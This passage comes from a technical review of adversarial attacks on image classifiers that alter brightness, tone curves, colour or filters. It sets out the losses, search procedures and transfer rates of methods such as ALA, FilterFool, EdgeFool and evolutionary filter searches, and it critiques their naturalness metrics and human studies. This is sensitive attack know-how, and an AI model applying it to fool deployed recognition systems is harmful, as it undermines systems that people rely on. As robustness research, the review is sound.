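The results on Places-365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, were similar. On 1,095 pictures, ALA's white-box success rate ranged from 96.4% to 99.0% across three networks. ALA pictures made against ResNet50 fooled DenseNet161 43.0% of the time and MobileNet-v2 54.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% and 70.3% for AdvCF.

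Sun and colleagues treat ALA's low NIQE scores as evidence that its pictures look natural, but PGD's score in the same table is a reason to doubt this. PGD's pictures scored worst, even though they are nearly identical to the originals, with no pixel value changed by more than two levels. NIQE may be very sensitive to faint noise. If it isn't, the original photographs would score about as badly as PGD's pictures, and ALA's altered versions would count as far more natural than the originals. Scores for the originals would settle the question, but they aren't included in the comparison.

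A third measure, PIQE, separates the attacks less. ALA scored 10.4 on ResNet50, the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack, while AdvCF scored 12.8 and FilterFool 16.4. Algorithms compute all three measures, and none can replace human judgement of whether a picture looks suspicious.

The workshop version of *ALA* includes a physical test. ResNet50 recognised a photograph of a cup but labelled the ALA version a modem. When Sun and colleagues photographed the cup under real lighting that imitated the altered lightness, ResNet50 again labelled it a modem. The test used only one cup, though, and lamps cannot reproduce a tone curve exactly.

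Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet50 on 12,000 images, half of them made by ALA. Its accuracy on ImageNet images with altered brightness rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. They report no comparison with fine-tuning on images with randomly altered brightness, which might have helped as much.

### The price of naturalness

An ablation study removes or adds parts of a method to measure what each contributes. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for ResNet50 with 64 segments. For the regularised versions in the table, they set β to 1 and drew the random starting parameters between 0 and 1.

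| Version of the attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve, parameters between 1/4 and 4 | 72.7% | – | – |
| Unconstrained curve | 92.5% | 0.060 | 39.9 |
| Unconstrained, with regularisation | 87.9% | 0.049 | 40.0 |
| Unconstrained, with regularisation and random start | 94.6% | 0.067 | 36.2 |

Regularisation lowered the attack's success rate by 4.5 percentage points. The drop was larger with fewer segments, at 6.4 points for 32 segments and 8.2 points for 16. Regularised images were closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS, but their NIQE scores were slightly worse.

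Keeping the order of light and shade appears to reduce the attack's success much more. Across the four networks, the rising curve's success rate was 14 to 22 percentage points lower than the unconstrained curve's. But the rising curve also has a minimum slope, so it cannot merge tones completely. The unconstrained curve can, and without regularisation the attack tends to produce flat segments. A rising curve with almost flat segments might narrow the gap, but the experiment does not include one, so the effect of preserving the order alone remains unknown.

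The random start restored the lost success rate and moved the pictures further from the originals. In the main setting, with parameters between −0.2 and 0.8, about 13 of the 64 segments slope down before the search begins. As with AdvCF's random curves, the middle tone typically shifts by only about 6% of the picture's lightness range. But Sun and colleagues note that the resulting lightness distributions are difficult for networks and that the attack often succeeds after a few iterations. They give no success rate for random curves without search.

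The starting point affected transfer even more. Images made against ResNet50 fooled VGG19 in 19.0% of cases with a fixed start, 39.3% with a random start, and 44.1% when the search also continued past its first success. LPIPS rose too, from 0.052 to 0.102 and 0.124. This agrees with the earlier evidence from SPA and AdvCF that larger tonal changes transfer better.

Part of the last gain has a simpler cause. An attack that stops at the first error does not change a picture that ResNet50 already misclassifies, so if VGG19 classified that picture correctly before the attack, it still does afterwards.

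NIQE improved over the same three versions, from 40.1 to 32.5 to 28.6. The pictures scored as more natural as they moved further from real photographs, which is another reason not to rely on the measure.

### EdgeFool and the enhancement of detail

*EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) disguises its attack as a common photo edit that sharpens fine detail. It splits the image I into a smooth part I_s and the remaining detail I_d = I − I_s, amplifies the detail, and recombines the two parts.

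A small convolutional network computes the smooth part. For each picture, the attacker trains it to minimise

10 · ‖I_s − I_g‖² + (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i).

I_g is the output of a standard smoothing filter, z_i is the classifier's logit for label i on the sharpened picture, and y is the original label. The first term trains the network to smooth the picture as the filter does, and the second trains it so that the sharpened picture fools the classifier. Training stops once the sharpened picture fools the classifier and the smoothing error is below a threshold.

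Like ALA, EdgeFool changes only the L channel. The new lightness is

100·f((I_s − 56)/100, 1) + 56 + 100·f(I_d/100, 15), with f(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^(−ab)) − 0.5.

The last term multiplies small details by about 3.75 (15/4) and levels off for large ones. As written, the first terms would compress all smooth tones into the range from 42 to 67, so the code probably rescales them.

This operation can give two pixels of the same lightness different values, so it is not a tone curve. For example, suppose two pixels both have a lightness of 50. One is in a flat area, where the smooth part is 50 and the detail is 0, so it stays at 50. The other is beside an edge, where the smooth part is 48 and the detail is 2. Its detail grows to about 7.4, so the pixel ends at about 55.4 if the smooth part keeps its value.

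EdgeFool's pictures fooled ResNet50 in more than 99% of cases, and 52% of those pictures also fooled AlexNet. They were harder to detect than norm-bounded noise. One detector smooths each picture with a 2 × 2 median filter and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It flagged 32% of EdgeFool's ImageNet pictures for ResNet50, compared with 95% for one variant of the fast gradient method. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the detections to the filter smoothing away some of the adversarial detail.

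### FilterFool and its two losses

The same three researchers generalised the method in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*. Their attack, FilterFool, can imitate any image filter whose output the attacker can compute. They tested it with gamma correction, a logarithmic curve and two kinds of detail enhancement.

Let I_e be the picture after the ordinary filter, so that δ_e = I_e − I is the change the filter makes. The network takes the original picture and produces its own change δ, and the attacked picture is I + δ. The structure loss measures how far the two changes differ:

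L_Str = ‖δ − δ_e‖² + 0.01 · (1 − SSIM(δ, δ_e)).

Squared error alone can leave visible artefacts in areas without texture, so Shamsabadi and colleagues add a structural similarity index (SSIM) term.

The semantic adversarial loss deals with a weakness of many attacks on ImageNet, which has 130 labels for dog breeds. Of 390 pictures of dogs that they attacked with I-FGSM, ResNet50 labelled 336 as another breed. Such an error counts as a success but may be of little use to an attacker. FilterFool therefore sorts the 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and minimises

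L_S-Adv = Σ_{i in G} max(z_i, 0) − max_{i not in G} z_i,

where G is the group that contains the original label. The first term lowers every positive logit in the group, and the second raises the strongest logit outside it.

The attacker trains the network separately for each picture, using the sum of the two losses, for up to 3,000 iterations. As with EdgeFool, training stops when the picture fools the classifier and the structure loss is below a threshold.

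The attack succeeded almost every time on all three tested networks (ResNet50, ResNet18 and AlexNet), and the wrong label almost always came from a different group than the correct one. The semantic loss also raised transfer to unseen networks by 8%. A label that is wrong only by breed transfers poorly because an unseen network may well assign the dog a different breed than the first network does.

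FilterFool's pictures closely matched the ordinary filtered ones, with average SSIM between 0.97 and 0.99. Shamsabadi and colleagues also showed 33 people the original, the FilterFool version and the ordinary filtered version for seven seconds and asked whether the two filtered pictures differed. In 83% of answers, people saw no difference. Both versions have the same visible edit, so the test measures resemblance to the filter and doesn't show whether people would find a filtered picture natural.

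### Separating the filter from the network's additions

The ordinary logarithmic curve changed ResNet50's label for 6% of pictures, while FilterFool's imitation of it did so for 100%. Both versions had an average SSIM of 0.97 with the original pictures. For the 94% of pictures whose label the ordinary curve did not change, the error depended on the small differences between the imitation and the real curve.

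Transfer between networks is a second way to distinguish ordinary filters from FilterFool. The table compares the ordinary filters with FilterFool images that Shamsabadi and colleagues made to fool one network and then tested on ResNet50.

| Filter | Ordinary filter | FilterFool, made against ResNet50 | Made against ResNet18 | Made against AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve | 6% | 100% | 14.6% | 15.4% |
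| Non-linear detail enhancement | 29% | 100% | 33.1% | 32.4% |

FilterFool's detail enhancement did only three or four points better than the ordinary filter on a network it was not made for, and the logarithmic version did about nine points better. Most of what FilterFool learned to add was therefore specific to one network, as faint norm-bounded noise usually is, while the visible filter affected every network.

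The published numbers do not allow the same comparison for gamma correction. FilterFool's main gamma setting uses an exponent of 2 (the paper writes the exponent as 1/γ and sets γ to 0.5). These pictures fooled ResNet50 in 99.9% of cases when made against it, and in 23.7% when made against either of the other networks. The text gives the ordinary filter's fooling rate, 39%, only for an exponent of 0.2, which is a much stronger edit and brightens the picture.

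Simple processing considerably reduced the attack's success. After mild JPEG compression, the gamma pictures still fooled ResNet50 in 43.6% of cases and the logarithmic ones in 36.3%. Compression damages fine patterns more than overall tones, so these losses are consistent with a fine hidden perturbation. But they are weak evidence on their own, because similar compression nearly halved the success of AdvCF, which uses true tone curves.

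### Tone curve or imitation

ALA gives pixels of the same colour the same new colour, regardless of their position or surroundings. On a grey photograph, it is therefore a global intensity transformation in the strict sense, although its tone curve may reverse the order of dark and light. On a colour photograph, the new red value can also depend on the old green and blue values, as in ReColorAdv.

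FilterFool's network can change pixels of equal value by different amounts, depending on what surrounds them. It has seven layers of 3 × 3 filters, followed by a layer that combines their results at each pixel. In the middle layers, the points each filter samples are spaced increasingly far apart. The published spacings imply that each output value can depend on a patch of 129 × 129 pixels, more than half the width of the 224 × 224 pictures. The network has about 32,000 weights, compared with 64 parameters for ALA. A real gamma curve with an exponent of 2 turns every pixel of value 0.5 into 0.25, whereas FilterFool can turn one such pixel into 0.23 and another into 0.27.

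The stopping threshold for gamma correction requires a structure loss below 0.0005. Such a small threshold suggests that the loss averages the squared error over pixel values between 0 and 1. If so, the typical deviation from the real filter can reach 5.7 of 255 levels. This exceeds the usual bound of 4 levels for attacks on ImageNet, although that bound applies to every pixel rather than to an average. For the logarithmic curve, the threshold of 0.003 allows a typical deviation of about 14 levels, nearly as much as a common form of the curve itself changes an image with evenly spread tones. The high SSIM scores suggest that the actual deviations were often smaller.

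FilterFool in effect applies a global intensity change and adds a perturbation fitted to the picture. Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem shows that the combination can produce pictures that neither part can produce alone, which is why it can be stronger than either. FilterFool does not search over exponents, so calling it a gamma attack in that sense would be misleading. Its near-perfect success is not evidence that gamma correction alone fools these networks, and the 6% success rate of the ordinary logarithmic curve suggests how weak a fixed mild curve can be.

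A simple test could separate the tonal part of FilterFool's change from the rest in each picture. It would average the output values that FilterFool gives to pixels at each input level in a colour channel, and use those averages as a tone curve. If the classifier still fails on the picture made with this curve, the tonal change is sufficient. If it classifies the picture correctly, the error depended on differences between pixels that started at the same level. Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report such a test.

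A defender who reversed the gamma curve would restore the overall tones but leave the learned perturbation in the picture. FilterFool's range of possible attacks is also harder to describe than that of a lightness curve. A defender can list the exponents in an interval or state limits on a curve's parameters, but FilterFool's possible pictures depend on the network's architecture, the course of its training and a threshold that the attacker chooses. Zhao and colleagues did not discuss FilterFool, but they raised a similar objection to cAdv, saying that its recolouring network has no well-defined set of possible changes.

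Later work on learned filters has moved further from tone curves. *Almost for Free* (2026), which cites EdgeFool, creates adversarial examples with convolutional image filters. These compute each new pixel value from a neighbourhood of old ones, so even one filter applied uniformly across the picture can give two equal pixels different new values.

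## Brightness, contrast and inversion attacks without access to gradients

ALA and FilterFool both need the classifier's gradients, which an attacker rarely has for someone else's system. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of attack that don't need them. A score-based attack uses the scores that the model returns for each label. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, and a transfer-based attack creates its images using a substitute model, without querying the target. Brightness and contrast edits suit the first two because they have few parameters to search.

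### The cost of a search in queries

Suppose the model returns probabilities. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by changing one parameter at a time:

∂p/∂θⱼ ≈ (p(θ + h·eⱼ) − p(θ))/h.

Here p(θ) is the probability of the correct label after an edit with parameters θ, h is a small number, and eⱼ selects parameter j. Each estimate takes one query for the current picture and one for each parameter. An edit with four parameters therefore needs 5 queries per step. An attack that adjusts every pixel value separately needs 3,073 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 268,204 on a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels.

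If the model returns only a label, the attacker can draw settings at random. When a share q of the settings fools the classifier, the first success takes 1/q queries on average, or 20 if q is 5%. The number of parameters can affect this average only by changing q. AdvCF's random curves, for example, succeeded less often when they had more segments. Trying every setting, as one might for a single gamma exponent, would take 194,481 queries for four sliders with 21 positions each.

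An evolutionary search also needs no gradients, and it uses the results of earlier queries to choose later ones. It works for norm-bounded noise too. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) evolves random images that start at the edge of the region the norm bound allows. Each of its candidates is a whole image, whereas a candidate in the attacks below is a short list of edits.

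Most of these attacks mix global intensity changes with other edits:

| Edit | What determines a pixel's new value | Global intensity change? |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, brightness, shifting one colour channel | Its old value | Yes |
| Solarisation (inverting values above a threshold) | Its old value | Yes, but not monotone |
| Contrast, autocontrast | Its old value and the tones of the whole picture | Yes, with a different curve for each picture |
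| Saturation, hue, conversion to greyscale | Its old red, green and blue values together | No, although its position is irrelevant |
| Sharpness | Its old value and its neighbours | No |
| Rotation, shifting, scaling | The picture content that moves to its position | No |

Applying several edits from the first three rows in sequence still gives one tone curve per channel for each picture. Clipping between steps can add flat sections to that curve that no single brightness or contrast change would produce.

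### Negative images

An attack that applies a fixed transformation, such as inversion, needs no search. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives (inverted pictures). They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

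| Test set | Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5, also trained on shifted and mirrored digits | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer network | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine-layer network | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| GTSRB, colour | Eight-layer network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| GTSRB, grey | Eight-layer network | 98.12% | 12.29% |
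| GTSRB, colour | People | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| GTSRB, grey | People | 98.00% | 96.41% |

On the colour signs, accuracy fell by 85.88 points from 98.54%, so the attack succeeded on at least 87% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. The success rate is higher if the network correctly classified the negatives of some pictures it had misclassified.

Inversion can move a pixel by the full 255 levels, from black to white, but it leaves mid-grey (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) unchanged. It reverses the sign of the difference between any two pixels but keeps its size. The output of a filter whose weights sum to zero, as an edge detector's roughly do, therefore also changes sign, apart from any constant term. Many networks set negative outputs to zero, so filters that responded strongly to the original image may not respond to the inverted one, while others become active. This mechanism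 follows from the arithmetic, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test it.

They point instead to variety in the training data. CIFAR-10 contains birds of many colours, so a network must learn to recognise birds regardless of colour. Traffic signs of the same kind look much alike, and the networks lost far more accuracy on them. Shifting and mirroring the MNIST training digits varies their position but not their tone, and accuracy on negatives fell in every repetition of that experiment.

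In the human test, ten people matched each sign to a chart of the 43 classes, without knowing that some pictures would be negatives. Their accuracy dropped by only 1.2 points on negatives of colour images and 1.6 points on negatives of grey ones, which is good evidence that inversion preserves the label of a traffic sign. The chart helped, because participants who could not rely on colour could still pick the only octagon. Hosseini and colleagues caution that inversion may not preserve the label in a dataset such as ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. Even when the label is preserved, a negative meets only the weakest standard of plausibility.

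*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) reported that fixed colour and intensity changes can alter the decisions of deployed commercial image classifiers.

### Searching sequences of edits

In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched for the sequence of common image edits that most reduces a model's accuracy. Like SPT, the attack is universal, because the same sequence is applied to every image. The set has ten kinds of edit: brightness, contrast, autocontrast, solarisation, separate shifts of the red, green and blue channels, saturation, greyscale and sharpness. All but the last three are global intensity changes. Each edit has up to 30 strengths, so there are 211 options at each step. This gives about 9.4 million three-step sequences and 418 billion five-step sequences.

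Random search draws a sequence, applies it to a batch of labelled pictures, measures the model's accuracy, and keeps the sequence with the lowest accuracy so far. The evolutionary search works as follows:

1. Draw ten random sequences and measure the model's accuracy under each.
2. Select parents with probability proportional to 1/accuracy, so a sequence that leaves 20% accuracy is four times as likely to be chosen as one that leaves 80%.
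3. Cut each pair of parents at a random point and swap the ends. Cutting (brightness, contrast, red shift) and (solarisation, sharpness, green shift) after the first step gives (brightness, sharpness, green shift) and (solarisation, contrast, red shift).
4. Replace each step with a random one with probability 0.1.
5. Measure the new sequences and repeat from step 2, for about 100 generations.

The table shows the model's accuracy under the worst sequence found. Volpi and Murino tested the face detector, a widely used software tool, on photographs with one face each, so its accuracy is the share of faces found.

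| Target | Steps | No attack | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Face detector | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Face detector | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% |

The evolutionary search found more damaging sequences than random search in every test. The CIFAR-10 comparison is uneven, because the evolutionary search took the best of three runs, about 3,000 sequences in all, while random search tried 1,000. On the other two tests, the evolutionary search did better with fewer trials, about 6,000 against random search's 10,000 on MNIST and 15,000 on the face detector. The evolutionary search's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points over three networks on CIFAR-10.

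On MNIST, the evolutionary search needed about 310 evaluations to find a sequence more harmful than 99.9% of random ones. Random search would have a 27% chance of doing so in the same number of trials (1 − 0.999³¹⁰). Most random sequences did the MNIST network little harm, so a test with only a few random edits could easily miss the harmful ones.

Each evaluation runs the model on 1,000 pictures for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, so a search takes millions of queries. An attack on a single picture takes far fewer, but the finished sequence works on new pictures without further queries. Volpi and Murino meant the method mainly for developers who want to test a model before release and who can run that many queries.

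They relied on a careful choice of edits and strengths instead of requiring the edits to preserve the label. Some of these choices are doubtful. For example, their solarisation inverts every value above a threshold between 0 and 20. With a threshold of 10, black stays black and white becomes black, so a white MNIST stroke disappears apart from its grey edges. Still, a network they trained on random sequences of the same edits kept 92.7% accuracy under the worst sequence the evolutionary search found for it. The edits therefore usually leave enough of the digit to classify it, and most of the drop to 12.2% comes from unfamiliar tones.

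The evidence is weaker for faces. Volpi and Murino noticed that the detector tended to fail when the edits hid or damaged features such as the nose. People might miss some of those faces too, but Volpi and Murino did not test this.

### Adversarial attributes

In *Black-box adversarial attacks by manipulating image attributes*, Wei, Guo and Li (2021) adjust the brightness, contrast, sharpness and chroma (the strength of colours) of each image, using only the model's predicted probabilities to fit the edit to that image. They chose these attributes because people already use different camera settings to get different styles. Only brightness and contrast are global intensity changes.

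Wei and colleagues keep the result realistic by bounding a norm of the attribute changes, v₁ to v₄. One such bound limits the largest change, and another limits √(v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + v₄²). Either can permit large pixel changes. For example, raising brightness by a factor of 1.2 lifts a value of 0.83 to white, a change of about 42 levels. A norm also gives equal weight to equal numerical changes in brightness and sharpness, although viewers may find one less acceptable than the other.

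The attack succeeded on up to 97.79% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 98.01% of ImageNet pictures, with an average of at most 300 queries per picture. With the finite-difference method described above, 300 queries would be enough for 60 steps with four attributes, but not for a single gradient estimate over all the values of a CIFAR-10 picture. These success rates are the highest among four networks (VGG16, AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet50), all from 2016 or earlier. The attack changed all four attributes together, so the rates don't show how often changes to brightness and contrast would succeed without sharpening.

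### Evolved photo filters

A second line of evolutionary attacks uses ready-made photo filters. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) searches for one sequence of filters to apply to all pictures, choosing from five filters with two parameters each. An outer evolutionary algorithm generates sequences of filters, and an inner one tunes the parameters of each sequence before the outer one compares them. If the outer algorithm tried 100 sequences and the inner one tested 50 settings for each, the attacker would need 5,000 evaluations, each on a whole batch of pictures.

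This search aims for a high attack success rate and a low detection rate, which is the share of altered pictures that an automatic detector flags. One sequence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one, so the algorithm ends with a set of compromises from which the attacker picks. *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Baia, Milani and Poggioni, 2021) added a measure of image quality. The detection rate and the quality measure both steer the search away from extreme edits, but neither is a test with people.

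Photo filters typically combine tone curves with tints and saturation changes, so a sequence of filters is only partly a global intensity change. *GLoFool*, a black-box attack, departs further from the strict definition because it also recolours separate regions. It first applies a combination of enhancement filters to the whole picture, then draws new colours for the regions from a range that widens until the attack succeeds or stops.

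### A comparison with gradient search

Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, searched a similar space with full access to the model, which gives an idea of how much gradients help. Their colour transformation replaces each pixel p, a list of its red, green and blue values, with A·p + b, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix and b is a list of three shifts. Each new colour value can therefore depend on all three old ones. If A multiplies all three channels by the same factor and the shifts are equal, this is the ordinary contrast and brightness change c·x + b. An earlier "blind-spot" attack, which they cite, used only this form.

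The attack first used a single transformation, consisting of one matrix and its shifts, with 12 parameters. It found pictures that the model gave a chosen wrong label, but some looked poor. Average SSIM with the originals was 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Chen and colleagues then sorted the pixels into 16 groups by their nearest reference colour and gave each group its own transformation, using 192 parameters in total. Average SSIM rose to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on SVHN.

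Chen and colleagues call the groups image segments, but a pixel's group depends only on its colour. Pixels of equal colour still change together, wherever they are, while two nearly equal colours on either side of a group boundary can move far apart. The researchers also combined the colour changes with small rotations, shifts and distortions, which are not intensity changes.

The gradient-based attack could choose which wrong label the classifier gave and require a high score for it. Each run took up to 10,000 iterations on the small networks and up to 50,000 on Inception-v3, where a good picture could take an hour. Wei and colleagues needed a few hundred queries, but they counted any wrong label as a success.

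Chen and colleagues also tested transfer by retraining the CIFAR-10 network from scratch and testing it on images made against the first copy. The images came from the combined attack, which used 16 colour groups and spatial changes.

| Required lead of the wrong label | Accuracy under the combined attack | Accuracy under C&W noise | SSIM of the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.6% | 82.8% | 0.96 |
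| 30 | 29.4% | 71% | 0.77 |

Requiring a larger lead helped the combined attack much more than it helped norm-bounded noise, but it also changed the pictures much more. Transfer between the two copies is easier than transfer to an unknown model because the copies share an architecture.

### Transfer to unseen models in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of unrestricted attacks are mostly between the colour attacks and newer ones built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. A diffusion-based attack alters the model's compressed representation of an image and uses the model to turn it back into an image, so colours, textures and shapes can change together.

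*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) found that Natural Color Fool (NCF) transferred best among the attacks that don't use a diffusion model. NCF fooled four unseen models in 39.6% of cases on average, while two versions of the paper's own diffusion-based attack scored 30.2 and 42.2 points higher. Fazlija and colleagues describe NCF as colouring each segment of a picture according to a realistic colour distribution, so the change is not global. *NatADiff* (2025) attributes NCF's lower transfer to the fact that it only changes colour. *TRAIL* (2025) tested five colour attacks but names a diffusion-based attack, DiffAttack, as the strongest earlier method.

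*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures. The team altered 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs to fool one network and tested the results on ten others. The table shows the average share of pictures misclassified by those ten, with each network's errors on unattacked pictures for comparison. DI-FGSM is a norm-bounded attack, and DiffAttack and IDATA use diffusion models. The averages for Inception-v3 are recalculated to exclude the success rate on Inception-v3 itself, which the published averages include.

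| Pictures made against | No attack | DI-FGSM | ReColorAdv | cAdv | DiffAttack | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 40.9% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.8% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 20.8% | 34.6% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 11.3% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 10.0% | 30.9% | 31.3% | 27.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% |

ReColorAdv, the only attack here that treats all pixels of one colour alike, transferred about as well as the norm-bounded attack in three of the four rows and clearly worse in the other. The diffusion-based attacks did better everywhere without moving further from the originals. For pictures made against ResNet-50, the LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.154 for ReColorAdv and 0.137 for DiffAttack. The gap in transfer was wider on four adversarially trained networks, where pictures made against Mixer-B caused 26.3% errors with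 ReColorAdv and 62.8% with IDATA.

Colour attacks did relatively well on photographs of 200 bird species. When images were made against one network, SENet154, and tested on two others, cAdv produced an error rate of 68.9%, compared with 47.5% for DiffAttack and 69.9% for IDATA. In the same test on photographs of cars, cAdv's error rate was only 38.3%. Colour helps to distinguish bird species but is little help in identifying a car's model, which would explain the difference. However, an expert might also assign a recoloured bird to another species, which raises a doubt about the bird results.

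Neither *TRAIL* nor *IDATA* includes ALA or AdvCF, and there appear to be no tests of whether either attack transfers to models from 2025 or 2026. The main evidence is still the results in the ALA and AdvCF papers, which all come from older networks.

The norm-bounded attacks in these comparisons are also far from the strongest. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks and found that many papers had left out strong competitors. OPS, the best attack in their gradient and input-transformation tests, fooled each of seven other undefended networks in at least 90% of cases, using images made against ResNet-50 with changes of up to 16 levels. The networks differ somewhat from those in *IDATA*, and 16 levels is four times the usual ImageNet bound. Even so, an attacker who cares about transfer but not visible noise now has much stronger options than changing colour or tone.

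## How people rate the altered images: the SCOOTER study

An unrestricted attack has no norm bound to stand in for human judgement, so a claim that people overlook its changes needs evidence from people. Fazlija and colleagues found little such evidence in the literature. Many papers on these attacks skipped the question or relied on automatic measures, and those with human raters typically left out safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many raters they needed. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposed a standard test called SCOOTER, which Fazlija and colleagues later ran on three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Participants rated the altered images from all six attacks as much less real, on average, than genuine photographs.

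### Three colour attacks

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest of the three. They started from "shape bias", the human tendency to categorise objects by shape rather than colour, and concluded that an attacker could change the colours freely. Their attack converts the picture to HSV, a colour space with three numbers per pixel. Hue (H) is the position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation (S) is 0 for grey and 1 for the strongest colour, and value (V) is the largest of the red, green and blue values. The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation:

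H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S′ = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1), V′ = V.

Large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish, so the stated aim is to find the smallest |δ_S| that changes the classifier's label. A random search with up to N = 1,000 trials approximates this. Trial i, counting from 0, draws δ_H between 0 and 1 and δ_S between −i/N and i/N. The search stops at the first wrong label. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and each later trial allows a slightly larger saturation shift. The search needs no gradients or scores from the classifier.

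With δ_H = 1/3, the orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the green (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). A grey of 0.5 has no saturation, so a hue shift alone leaves it unchanged. Adding δ_S = 0.2 turns the grey into the faint green (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) if the software gives grey a hue of 0, as is usual. Apparent brightness can change even though V stays fixed. For example, a hue shift of 0.5 turns pure blue into pure yellow, which raises its value under the usual greyscale formula from 11% to 89% of white. The attack treats all pixels of one colour alike but, like other hue and saturation edits, is not a global intensity transformation.

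On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial fooled the network on more than 14% of pictures. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, while that of a VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran had also trained on randomly shifted pictures fell only from 89.9% to 69.1%. Because the search has just two parameters, it rarely reaches a particular wrong label. The targeted version succeeded on 35.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) measured a success rate of only 1.2% on ImageNet in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*.

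Hosseini and Poovendran printed examples to support their claim that the results look natural. Bhattad and colleagues thought people could easily distinguish the pictures, and Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues objected that even small shifts can produce unnatural colours.

Bhattad and colleagues' attack, cAdv, recolours a greyscale copy of the picture with a pretrained colourisation network. The attacker uses gradient steps to adjust the colour hints that guide this network and the mask that marks where they apply. Some things, such as roads, have a predictable colour, and viewers would notice if it changed. The attack therefore sorts the picture's colours into eight clusters and takes its initial hints from the original colours of the clusters that the network predicts with the most certainty.

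*Natural Color Fool* (NCF) draws on a library of colour distributions from real photographs, with 20 for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. It identifies what the picture contains, picks a distribution for each part, and mixes them in proportion to area into one target distribution. Each pixel's colour x, in Lab, then becomes

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H,

where T is a 3 × 3 matrix, μ is the picture's mean colour and μ_H is the target's. A substitute network selects the most harmful of 50 random targets, and gradient steps change the entries of T by up to 0.2. The attack repeats this ten times and keeps the best result. The formula applies the same matrix everywhere, so pixels of equal colour stay equal, and the segments affect only the choice of target. NCF is therefore closer to a global change than Fazlija and colleagues' description of it suggests, although it mixes lightness and colour.

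### Pictures, participants and ratings

All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained with changes of up to 4 levels. It was the most robust ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard at that bound, and Fazlija and colleagues chose it so that faint noise would not be enough to fool it.

The researchers selected 2,966 photographs from ImageNet, at most three per class, that the network classified correctly with high confidence. Each shows exactly one object with an ImageNet label. They removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, borders, filters or other visible edits, because participants might have rated those as altered too. They ran each attack on every photograph and included only the successful results in the study.

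Participants came from Prolific, a marketplace for online studies, and earned about £9 an hour. They first had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake and pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. All had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind, but many failed the plates. Some of those who failed never chose the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests inattention rather than poor colour vision.

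The 346 people who completed the study each rated 50 real pictures and 50 pictures from one of the attacks, shown one at a time in random order. They used a scale from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). Six more items checked whether they were paying attention. Three were badly corrupted pictures that anyone should rate as modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks.

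This design avoids two weaknesses of the AdvCF user study: workers saw the original beside two attacked versions, and they had to prefer one of the two. But SCOOTER's participants never said what the pictures showed, so their ratings measure whether people notice the change, not whether they would still give the picture its original label.

### Equivalence within a margin

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two averages are equal. If they do not, the averages may be nearly equal, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect a real difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call reporting such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Here it would also reward careless research, because an attacker could claim to have shown that a picture looks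 natural after asking very few people.

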